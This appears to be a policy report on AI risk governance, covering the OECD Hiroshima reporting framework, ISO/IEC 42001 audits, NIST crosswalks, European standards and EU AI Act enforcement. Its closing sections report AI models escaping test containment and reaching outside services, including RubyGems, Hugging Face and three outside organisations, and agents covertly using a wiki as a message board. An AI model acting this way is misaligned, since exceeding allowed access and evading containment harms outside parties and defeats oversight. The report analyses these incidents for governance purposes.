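The OECD launched a new version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, during the French presidency of the G7. At the launch, the OECD (2026) said it wanted more small companies to take part and had tested the form with organisations from seven countries. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use them, and the form marks which questions suit each role. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes followed by space for explanation.

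Several additions bring the form closer to the frontier labs' practice. A company can tick a box to report that it has capability thresholds, for example for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A follow-up question about severe risks refers to the Seoul commitments by name. Another question covers who can approve a system's deployment, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. The possible answers to a question on controls for AI agents include "Not currently implemented", which makes it easier for a company to admit that it has none.

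The new form also allows for inherited safeguards. In the cybersecurity section, a company can tick a box to show that it has delegated a responsibility by contract to its model or infrastructure supplier. The Indian software company that built a hospital assistant on Heron would have had trouble explaining such an arrangement in some parts of the old form. But the tick doesn't show whether the company has ever checked the supplier's work.

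A company can still complete version 2.0 without naming any risk from its own products. Falkenried, the imaginary Hamburg company that sells software for insurance claims, answers the question on how it classifies risks by ticking the box for an internal list of risk areas, which it doesn't have to show anyone. The follow-up on severe risks requires a written answer, but a company without formal thresholds may describe its "policies, decision criteria, or governance processes" instead. Falkenried writes that a committee considers severe risks case by case. It gives no examples of situations in which its systems could be dangerous, because these are optional.

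Falkenried then ticks "internal red teaming" and "incident reports." Later it has to describe its privacy measures, and a careful reader might guess from these that leaks are a concern. But it never has to mention that its software could reject a valid claim or reveal somebody's medical file.

The OECD could fix this by requiring each company to name the most serious harm one of its systems could plausibly cause, and the test that would detect it. Many companies would dislike the requirement, and some might stop reporting. They would be less likely to object if they could describe a type of system without naming the product.

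### What the authors of the reports told researchers

Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, approached all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025. Eleven agreed to talk: seven Japanese companies (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four American ones (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). The researchers interviewed each company online for 30 to 45 minutes in April or May. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers, and they spoke anonymously and for themselves. Most of them then met the researchers, officials and other academics in Tokyo on 3 June.

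The companies had written for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD, or hoped to influence regulators at home. Firms that sell to other businesses wanted to help their customers decide what to buy, while others wrote for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also valued the effect on their own staff. To answer the questions, they had to bring together departments that seldom discussed AI, which helped clarify who was responsible for what.

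That last benefit is the best evidence in the interviews that the process affected companies rather than just describing them. The process was also laborious, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain to the departments whose help they needed. Some interviewees only had to rearrange public material, while others had to collect new information, which amounted to a small internal audit.

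Ema and colleagues also noticed that companies used words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses. Fujitsu's April 2025 report uses "quality" in two senses. In one answer, Fujitsu treats AI risks in general as "quality issues" and handles them through its existing quality assurance process. In a later answer, quality is only one of three perspectives from which it assesses risk, alongside security and ethics. Two companies could therefore both report a "quality review" when one had looked only for wrong answers and the other had also considered discrimination and data theft.

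The strongest disagreement was over ranking. When the researchers presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, some participants objected. Ema and colleagues came to share much of their concern. They feared that companies would write their reports to score well, or stop taking part if honest answers lowered their rank, and they preferred to give companies credit for openness when they submit a report. The risk is real for a voluntary scheme, but companies with weak practices have the most to lose from a ranking, so their objections are not a good reason to avoid comparison altogether. An assessor could, for instance, publish the evidence for each answer without calculating a total score.

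The interview sample left out Anthropic and every participant from Canada, Germany, Israel, Korea and Romania, and it included nobody who had decided against reporting. Some companies shared a session, which may have made people less frank about their employers. The interviews are good evidence about why large Japanese companies took part, but weak evidence about whether doing so made their AI safer.

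### The OECD and Brookings reviews

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, OECD, September 2025) analysed the first 20 reports and summarised the organisations' answers in each of the seven areas. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand a model's behaviour. Large technology companies were further ahead on risks to society as a whole, and few other organisations had much watermarking in place.

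These findings rest on the companies' own accounts, and a single round of reports can't establish a trend. A company that wrote in April 2025 that its testing was improving may have been right, but there was no earlier report to compare it with. The OECD also found that companies' approaches broadly matched frameworks such as its own AI Principles, which is not very surprising because the code builds on those principles and the reporting form follows the code.

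Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports published by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the form, and collected 110 survey responses. The survey had between 8 and 20 questions, depending on how well the respondent knew the process, and most were open-ended. Researchers were the largest group of respondents, so the answers reflect the views of people who study AI governance more than those of typical AI buyers. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness is probably much lower among ordinary customers than among people willing to answer a survey about the framework.

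The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as companies that use AI. A buyer comparing how thoroughly two suppliers tested their models might therefore find a corporate policy in one report and a test programme in the other.

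Most answers were also general and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark result, and often left unclear whether a measure was in use or only planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company could answer that it protected privacy without explaining how it removed personal details from its training data.

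Telecommunications and IT services companies gave methodical accounts of their ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. They had added AI to their existing risk management and wrote little about frontier risks. Most of the Japanese participants are companies of this kind. Bogen and colleagues see this as limited engagement with AI-specific problems. That criticism seems fair for a company that trains powerful models, but a telecoms operator that only connects someone else's model to its customer records may be right to rely on its existing security department.

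The gap matters more when a company does both. NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions research on lightweight Japanese language models and data checks for "the LLMs [large language models] we provide". But in response to the question about protecting model weights, NTT writes that its systems use existing models and that it does not currently train them further. NTT may have had different systems in mind, but a reader cannot tell which systems each answer covers.

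### Why a longer report may tell less

Page counts look like an easy way to measure effort. The annex by Bogen and colleagues gives a page count for every report, and the American reports are about twice as long as the others.

| Country | Reports | Total pages | Average | Median | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 134 | 14.9 | 15 | ABEJA, 10; Hitachi and NEC, 18 |
| United States | 7 | 198 | 28.3 | 28 | Anthropic, 10; Microsoft, 60 |

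Microsoft accounts for a good part of the gap, since the American average falls to 23 pages without it. Anthropic's report is as short as that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese AI company, but Anthropic publishes more about its tests than ABEJA does once its system cards are counted.

In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does little more than refer the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website, or to other documents Anthropic has published. The printed questions make up about half the report. Anthropic had already documented much of its practice elsewhere and saw no need to repeat it, whereas a company with fewer public documents had to write its answers from scratch.

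A long report can also be misleading. The second-longest of the 24 reports, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A company that writes for customers' engineers will also need more pages than one that writes for the public, even if their practices are identical.

However, the hub that Anthropic's report links to can change at any time, so someone who reads the report in 2027 may not find what the company was describing in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put the substance in the report itself, even if they have to paste it in. Anthropic could do that in an afternoon, and readers would then have a dated record to hold the company to.

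### NTT and Anthropic on the same question

One question in the first version was how the company tests a model or system before it leaves development, for instance by red teaming. NTT replied that it seeks third-party red teaming for language models used by the general public. For systems within an organisation that look up documents and pass them to a language model, it said its own teams check that everything works. Anthropic answered only by referring to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its hub.

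Taken alone, NTT's answer is clearly better. NTT reports that it applies a stricter test to public systems and that outsiders carry it out. The stricter test is sensible because a public chatbot attracts more attackers than a tool for a few hundred employees. But NTT does not name the testers, give a result or explain what result would stop a launch. The word "seek" could mean either that NTT always gets such a test or only that it tries to. On the five-level scale, the answer shows a document and suggests some operation.

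Anthropic's answer contains almost no evidence by itself, but its links lead to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic put through uplift trials, which is direct evidence of operation. Anthropic would therefore rank behind NTT in a comparison of the forms alone, but far ahead if the linked documents were included.

Fujitsu answered the same question at greater length. It named a tool that blocks attacks and an automatic scanner, developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel, that covers more than 7,700 known weaknesses of generative AI. This is more specific than NTT's answer and easier to check, but Fujitsu does not report how many of its own models failed the scanner's tests or what it changed afterwards.

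NTT admitted in its report that it had no reward programme for people who find flaws and did not publish the sources of its training data. It monitored its document-lookup systems in response to incidents and had not yet decided whether to check them regularly. These admissions make the rest of the report more believable, because a report written purely for publicity would probably have left them out. NTT also wrote that it drew its risk definitions from Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the EU's AI Act. It did not mention the labs' frameworks as a source, and its three risk levels (prohibited, high and limited) look more like European law than like Anthropic's capability thresholds.

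### The second round

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's page listed 35 reports for 2026, compared with 25 in the first round. The first-round total is one higher than in the Brookings review because Infosys, the first Indian participant, reported at the end of December 2025.

| Country | First round | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
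| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 3 | 2 |

France accounts for the whole net increase. It held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so French organisations had more chances to hear about the form and more encouragement to fill it in. Most of the ten are small or specialised, though they include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Encouragement from the host does not always work. No Italian organisation appears in either round, although Italy held the presidency in 2024, while the OECD was developing the form, and two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, helped shape it.

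Japanese participation was roughly steady, with eight companies compared with nine in the first round. Six of the nine returned and two new ones joined, while ABEJA, SoftBank and Preferred Networks did not return. Eight is a small number given that Japan started the process and the AI Guidelines for Business recommend it to developers of the most advanced systems. This may be partly because few Japanese companies develop such systems, and because a company can follow the code without filing a report.

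Mistral, Naver and Samsung are missing from the reports. Mistral helped shape the first form and pledged in May 2026 to report using the second, but it had not appeared in either round. Its Seoul framework was also overdue at the end of 2025. Naver and Samsung were not on the list of pledges, and Naver's checks on its own services are better evidence of its practice than a missing report. South Korea's two entries came from a preparatory school and a company called By My Side Labs.

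Many other pledges also went unfulfilled. The OECD named about 55 organisations that had promised in May to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had a report on the page by 30 November. Those without one included SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and Amazon, which had all reported in the first round. About 15 organisations that were not on the list of pledges also reported, including NTT, Hitachi and Anthropic. The OECD had asked companies that wanted a place in its next review to report by 1 September, and it published 31 of the 35 reports in a single batch on 2 October, so a few more may have been awaiting publication. Even so, the form takes only an afternoon to fill in, which makes this one of the easiest promises in AI governance to keep, and the low rate is a reason for caution about pledges that require more work.

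Sixteen organisations appear in both rounds, if the unnamed American entry in 2026 is Google's, as the unnamed entry in the first round was. A second report is more useful than a first because readers can check whether earlier plans were carried out. In April 2025, NTT planned to set up help desks for individual projects and monitor the inputs and outputs of its document-lookup systems. It was also preparing training materials for the whole group and had scheduled a transparency report. A launch date, the number of staff trained or an example of a fault caught by the monitoring would show that NTT had carried out one of these plans. A second report that only reworded them would add very little.

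The change of form makes such comparisons harder, because a company's answer may change only because the question did. In 2025, NTT had no programme to reward people for finding flaws. In version 2.0, the corresponding question has boxes for "recognition and reputation incentives" and "internal incentives and culture" as well as for paid rewards. A company in NTT's position could truthfully tick one of the first two because of a long-standing staff award. Its second report would then list an incentive programme that its first did not, even though nothing in the company had changed.

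## Standards, crosswalks and certificates

The OECD doesn't check whether a Hiroshima report is true. A company that wants more convincing evidence of its safety work can use a standard, but the documents called standards differ greatly in force.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | European harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Voluntary advice | Requirements for managing AI | Technical route to meeting a law |
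| First published | January 2023 | December 2023 | 2026, for the AI Act's first candidate |
| What a company can get from it | Ideas to adapt | A certificate from a private auditor | A presumption that it meets the matching legal duty |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides its AI Risk Management Framework into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which a system will run and the harm it could do there, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response. Each function lists short outcomes, and companies may pick the ones that suit them. NIST stresses that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", so a company can't fail the framework. Two of the outcomes are that a company decides how much risk it will tolerate and that the remaining risk stays within that tolerance, so a company with a very high tolerance could achieve both.

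ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter because an auditor can find that a company has not met a requirement. The standard requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

If a company follows a European harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may meet those requirements in another way, but then it has to prove that it meets them.

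### Red teaming in two texts

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one guideline or standard to those of another. An American customer might send a questionnaire based on NIST's framework to a company in Nagoya that follows Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. With a crosswalk, the company can look up which parts of the Guidelines deal with each question.

NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute produced two crosswalks in 2024. The first compares terms. The second, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, compares concepts under 39 topics, citing the relevant passages in each text and commenting on how they differ. For 33 topics the comment is "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference, though there may still be some.

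Red teaming comes under "Adversarial", one of the other six topics. On the American side, that row refers to three outcomes. One is that the company evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience, and another is that its policies encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset". Neither mentions red teaming, which presumably comes from NIST's Playbook, a companion list of suggested actions that also supplied the crosswalk's topics.

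For Japan, the row cites two appendix entries, one for providers and one for business users. The main text of version 1.2, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in English, has short versions of both. Under these, providers should track new methods of attack and deal with weaknesses. Business users should follow the provider's security instructions and take care not to enter confidential information.

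Both sides treat attacks as a risk. The Japanese entries add a task for the customer but omit red teaming, so a company that worked only from them could read about new attacks without ever trying them on its own product.

However, the row makes the Guidelines look weaker than they are. Their part on advanced AI systems recommends red teaming and refers readers to the Japanese institute's own guide to the method. The crosswalk cites that part under "Safety" and under testing, but not under "Adversarial". On red teaming, the Guidelines differ from NIST mostly in scope, since NIST suggests it for AI systems in general and the Guidelines mainly for advanced ones. A company in Osaka with an ordinary customer-service chatbot could therefore reasonably conclude from the Guidelines that it didn't need to do red teaming.

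Some of the 33 apparent matches are also doubtful. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, the earlier comparison of terms, found no definition of explainability, interpretability or privacy in the Guidelines, and no clear mention of resilience. Five months later, the second crosswalk noted no differences on these subjects. Both can be true if the Guidelines discuss a subject without defining it, but a reader who saw only the second crosswalk would expect closer agreement than there is.

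Another match looks like a mistake. The row on security cites the Guidelines' eighth principle, which is about education, while the row on "Risky Emergent Behavior" cites the fifth, which is about security. In the Guidelines, security means keeping outsiders from tampering with an AI system. Frontier labs worry more about a different problem, which is that training may make a model able to help with cyberattacks.

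NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also lists a December 2024 crosswalk between the framework and a guidebook on trustworthy AI by TTA, a Korean standards body. It lists none for an Indian text. NIST staff review submissions for accuracy, but a listing is not an endorsement and does not mean that either text fully covers the other.

Even a perfect crosswalk would compare only documents. Suppose the company in Osaka and an insurer in Ohio both report that they evaluate security and resilience. The Osaka company has four engineers who attack its chatbot before every update. The insurer sends its supplier a questionnaire once a year and files the answer. Both reports are truthful and would fall in the same row of the crosswalk, so somebody would have to look at the companies' records to tell them apart.

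### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, step by step

Falkenried, the imaginary insurance software company, decides to apply for a certificate. ISO does not inspect companies, so Falkenried hires a private certification body. Falkenried also chooses what the certificate will cover, and it includes the claims software but leaves out the chatbot its staff use to draft emails.

The auditor first reviews Falkenried's documents, including its AI policy, its list of responsibilities, its risk assessment and a statement of which of the standard's controls it uses and why it omits the others. If the company has never assessed its risks, the auditor will require it to do so before the audit continues.

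The auditor then checks whether people follow the documents. *NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001 Crosswalk*, which Microsoft prepared from the final draft of the standard and NIST publishes, suggests what to look for. It lists clauses on assessing and treating risks and on assessing a system's impact, along with guidance on documenting data, tools, computing power and staff. At Falkenried, the auditor picks a model update from March and asks who approved it, what the risk assessment was and whether anyone dealt with the complaints that followed. A claims handler explains what she does when the software rejects a claim that looks valid.

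If an important requirement is missing altogether, Falkenried has to fix this before it gets a certificate. For a smaller lapse, such as two unsigned approvals, a plan to correct it is usually enough. Somebody at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The auditor checks that Falkenried has a process for finding and handling risks, and samples the evidence that the firm uses it. The auditor doesn't have to attack the software. On the five-level scale, a good audit gives strong evidence of a document and of organisation, and some evidence of operation. It doesn't establish how often the software wrongly rejects a claim.

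The lab that trained Heron could also apply for a certificate. Its auditor would ask whether the lab had assessed the risk that Heron might help someone make a pathogen, who had reviewed the results and whether staff had carried out the plan. But the standard has no capability thresholds, so the auditor would have no basis for deciding that a score of 74% on the biology questions was too high. The lab could therefore pass by setting a lax limit and following its own procedure. A certificate can also cover only one product and leave out the lab's most dangerous research model.

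Falkenried can leave biology tests to its supplier, but a customer who sees Falkenried's certificate might assume somebody has tested the model for severe risks.

An audit could still expose some badly chosen tests. Hoshikawa, the imaginary tutoring company, tested its app on pathogens but not on self-harm. The standard requires the company to consider how the system could affect people. A competent auditor would probably ask why an assessment of an app for children left out self-harm, though one who knew little about children might not.

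### Counting certificates

Infosys and Anthropic have both announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic trains frontier models, whereas Infosys mostly builds services for clients, so the two audits must have covered very different risks. A customer would have to read the scope of each certificate to find out which risks its audit covered.

National comparisons need better data than company announcements, which come from the firms that most want publicity. The obvious source is ISO's annual survey, but the edition summarised in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers sixteen standards, not including ISO/IEC 42001. The survey does show how widely a management standard can spread. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had 96,709 certificates in 2024, and ISO 14001 had 676,232, covering nearly 1.2 million sites. The potential market for AI certificates is also large. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*,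 a page by Estonia's standards body, reports that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025.

Researchers have had little time to measure what an AI certificate changes. The standard is three years old, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, their requirements for its auditors, only in 2025. As with ISO 14001, any benefit will probably depend on how seriously a company implements the standard.

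### European standards in late 2026

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A joint committee drafts each standard and sends it to national members for comment, a stage called the enquiry. The members normally hold a formal vote before publication. The Commission then reviews the published text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after this citation.

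This work fell behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut that lets members skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and leave any comments for the next version. CMS, an international law firm, reported that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members thought the changes could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because under the shortcut a flaw pointed out during the enquiry can stay in the published standard until the next revision. The committee had already faced criticism over its openness and its mix of experts, including a complaint about both to the European Ombudsman.

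EN 18286, on quality management, is the most advanced of the standards. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, when the standard was still a draft, that it is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records its formal approval on 11 June 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, now lists it among 18 documents that the committee has published, with another 35 in development.

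One of those 35 is the standard on managing risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft of it, *AI Risk Management* (2026), only went out for enquiry in May. Companies therefore have a European standard for organising their compliance work, but not yet one for the harder task of judging the risks.

The approval of EN 18286 does not settle its legal status. In the summer, iTeh Standards still marked it "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, calls it a harmonised standard and gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect. Whatever the effective date, a company can rely on the presumption of conformity only if the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

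Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act. A Munich company that sells software for this can follow EN 18286 before any citation, organise its work around ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, or design its own system. None of these options gives it a presumption of conformity, so it has to be ready to show how its practice meets each legal requirement. Even following a cited standard would be only part of that work, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Developers of general-purpose models have a separate route in the EU code of practice.

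### Whether standards are worth the trouble

Supporters of standards argue that they give companies a common language, and the crosswalks partly support this. Officials from two countries matched 39 topics, and a company can use the result to navigate a foreign text. But the officials matched topics even where one side had not defined the term, so a shared heading is weak evidence that both sides mean the same thing by it.

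The language can also change at its source for reasons unrelated to safety. On 29 September 2026, the White House ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that this complicates the terminology of governance programmes but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST's main page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Japanese companies that took their vocabulary from NIST now share it with ISO and the EU, but no longer entirely with the American government.

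The case for outside audits is stronger because an auditor, unlike a reader of a Hiroshima report, can ask to see the record of a particular update. The main weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a customer. ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation, in which another body checks the certifier, should help. CEPA reports that Britain's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026. A certificate from an accredited body deserves more trust than one from a consultant who also wrote the company's policy.

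Critics object that certificates reward paperwork, and they are partly right. Falkenried could pass with tidy procedures and rather shallow tests. Tamarind, the imaginary company whose engineers attack its loan assistant every Friday, would fail at the first stage because it has no AI policy. Yet Tamarind could probably write down its routine in a week or two, making it less dependent on two people. Falkenried would need much longer to learn to test as well as Tamarind does. So a certificate is a poor way to rank the two companies, although applying for one might help Tamarind.

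The last argument is that standards reduce costs for companies that sell abroad. An Indian software company with customers in Tokyo, Seoul and Frankfurt would like to prepare its evidence once. ISO/IEC 42001 should help with customers' questionnaires, because the same risk assessments and approval records can answer most of them. It helps less with the law, because Europe wrote its own standard, EN 18286, instead of simply adopting the international one. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must still work out what else the AI Act requires. A large exporter can afford that work, but a firm of thirty people may have to choose between preparing a second set of documents and hiring another tester.

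## When law turns a voluntary practice into a duty

A company can let its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lapse or withdraw a voluntary safety framework without breaking any law. Once a statute requires the framework, an authority can demand it and penalise a company that doesn't have one. The European Union and California have turned practices that the frontier labs began voluntarily into legal duties, and Korea has done so in a weaker form.

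California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, directly requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as Anthropic chose to do in 2023. The EU's AI Act sets more general duties. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how to do this. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Developers may follow the code or comply with the Act in another way.

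The Act presumes conformity only for companies that follow harmonised standards, and lets the others rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. CSET loosely describes the benefit of signing the code as a "presumption of conformity". The practical benefit is similar, because a signatory knows what the regulator will ask for.

The code also commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, so their duties can grow without anyone amending the text. If several labs adopt a better biology test, a signatory that keeps the old one may no longer comply. The effect is less clear when a leading lab weakens a practice, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Other signatories could argue that the state of the art no longer includes such a commitment.

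### Which developers the EU code covers

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on another two trillion tokens would put it just over, although it would probably be hardly any more dangerous.

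The experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover too many models. In a statement reprinted with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider what models can do, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Without these changes, a developer well behind the frontier could have to produce the same documents as OpenAI.

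### What a covered developer must do

If the lab that trained Heron signs the code, it first needs a framework that sets out risk tiers (the code's version of capability thresholds) and the safeguards for each. At least one tier must be beyond anything its models have reached, and the lab must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts Heron on the market. The Commission's AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

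The lab must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its tiers. The tiers must include a safety margin in case the tests are weak or people get around the safeguards. Heron scored slightly higher than specialists on the biology questions. If the lab has a tier for models that match specialists, it would have trouble arguing that Heron is safely below that tier. It would then have to add safeguards and assess Heron again before release.

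Before release, the lab also sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. After release, the lab must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including some with very few safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. These duties have an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

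If Heron then contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the lab has two days to report it. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and up to fifteen for other serious harm. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries, using information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

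Much of the safety and security chapter in the EU's code of practice comes from the labs. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, equates the frameworks the code requires with the labs' own safety policies and calls the model reports "basically system cards". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches what companies already did to the chapter's measures. The table shows where the code goes further than existing practice.

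| Part of the code | What the labs already had | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published safety policies | An unredacted copy for the AI Office, and a dated changelog with reasons |
| Risk tiers | Capability thresholds | An estimate of when the developer will pass its current highest tier |
| Risks always assessed | Mostly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Harmful manipulation, and loss of control as a category of its own |
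| Model report | System cards | A duty to justify the remaining risk to a regulator |
| Outside evaluation | Tests by evaluators the lab chose to invite | Free access for enough evaluators, and protection from retaliation |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary disclosure | Fixed deadlines |

The changelog would have recorded the small edit Naver made to its 2024 framework without changing the date. But companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in requiring companies to set their risk tiers in advance, because they then cannot quietly raise their limits the week before a launch. A lab could still choose lax tiers from the start, but the AI Office, unlike an ISO auditor, can test the model and order the lab to reduce the risk.

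The public, however, may learn less from the code than from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish their frameworks. The code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET considers this a serious weakness. It also means that when a company publishes nothing, outsiders can no longer infer that it has no framework.

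### The first four months of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists its new powers. The Commission can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers can also lead to a fine. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds talks with the provider, which can offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make these binding.

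Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than thirty companies about copyright. An unstated number of developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release.

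A company must answer those questions, whereas it can decline to answer any in the Hiroshima process. If it ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. Japan's government had no such option when companies refused to cooperate with its inquiries.

Several incidents soon tested the new system. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. A Commission spokesperson would not give the report's date. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks. In another case, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had not filed the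 required report (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The RubyGems case is good evidence that a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance, even by a company that signed the code and has many lawyers. The duty applied in May, but the Commission could not yet penalise anyone for ignoring it. A similar failure now would better test whether fines make a difference.

On 11 September, the spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. OpenAI and Anthropic then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

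The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests in November. A panel of independent scientists had contributed questions. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Answering the last question properly requires evidence of what a company does in practice, so sending its framework again would not be enough.

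These steps were all requests and warnings, not fines, binding orders or recalls, so they do not yet show what the Commission would do about a poor answer. The Commission may also be short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the evaluation unit had 36 people, whereas the drafters of the safety chapter had supported an AI safety unit of 100. If ten providers each released three covered models a year, the AI Office would have thirty model reports to read as well as incidents to investigate. The Office has, however, acted on another of the drafters' requests, for a special whistleblower channel.

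### Models that escape during testing

The incidents also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act mostly regulates products on the European market and exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Commission can act on a break-in by an unreleased model.

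The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Signatories of the code accepted much the same principle. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, because a safety assessment that begins on launch day is too late to prevent a laboratory accident.

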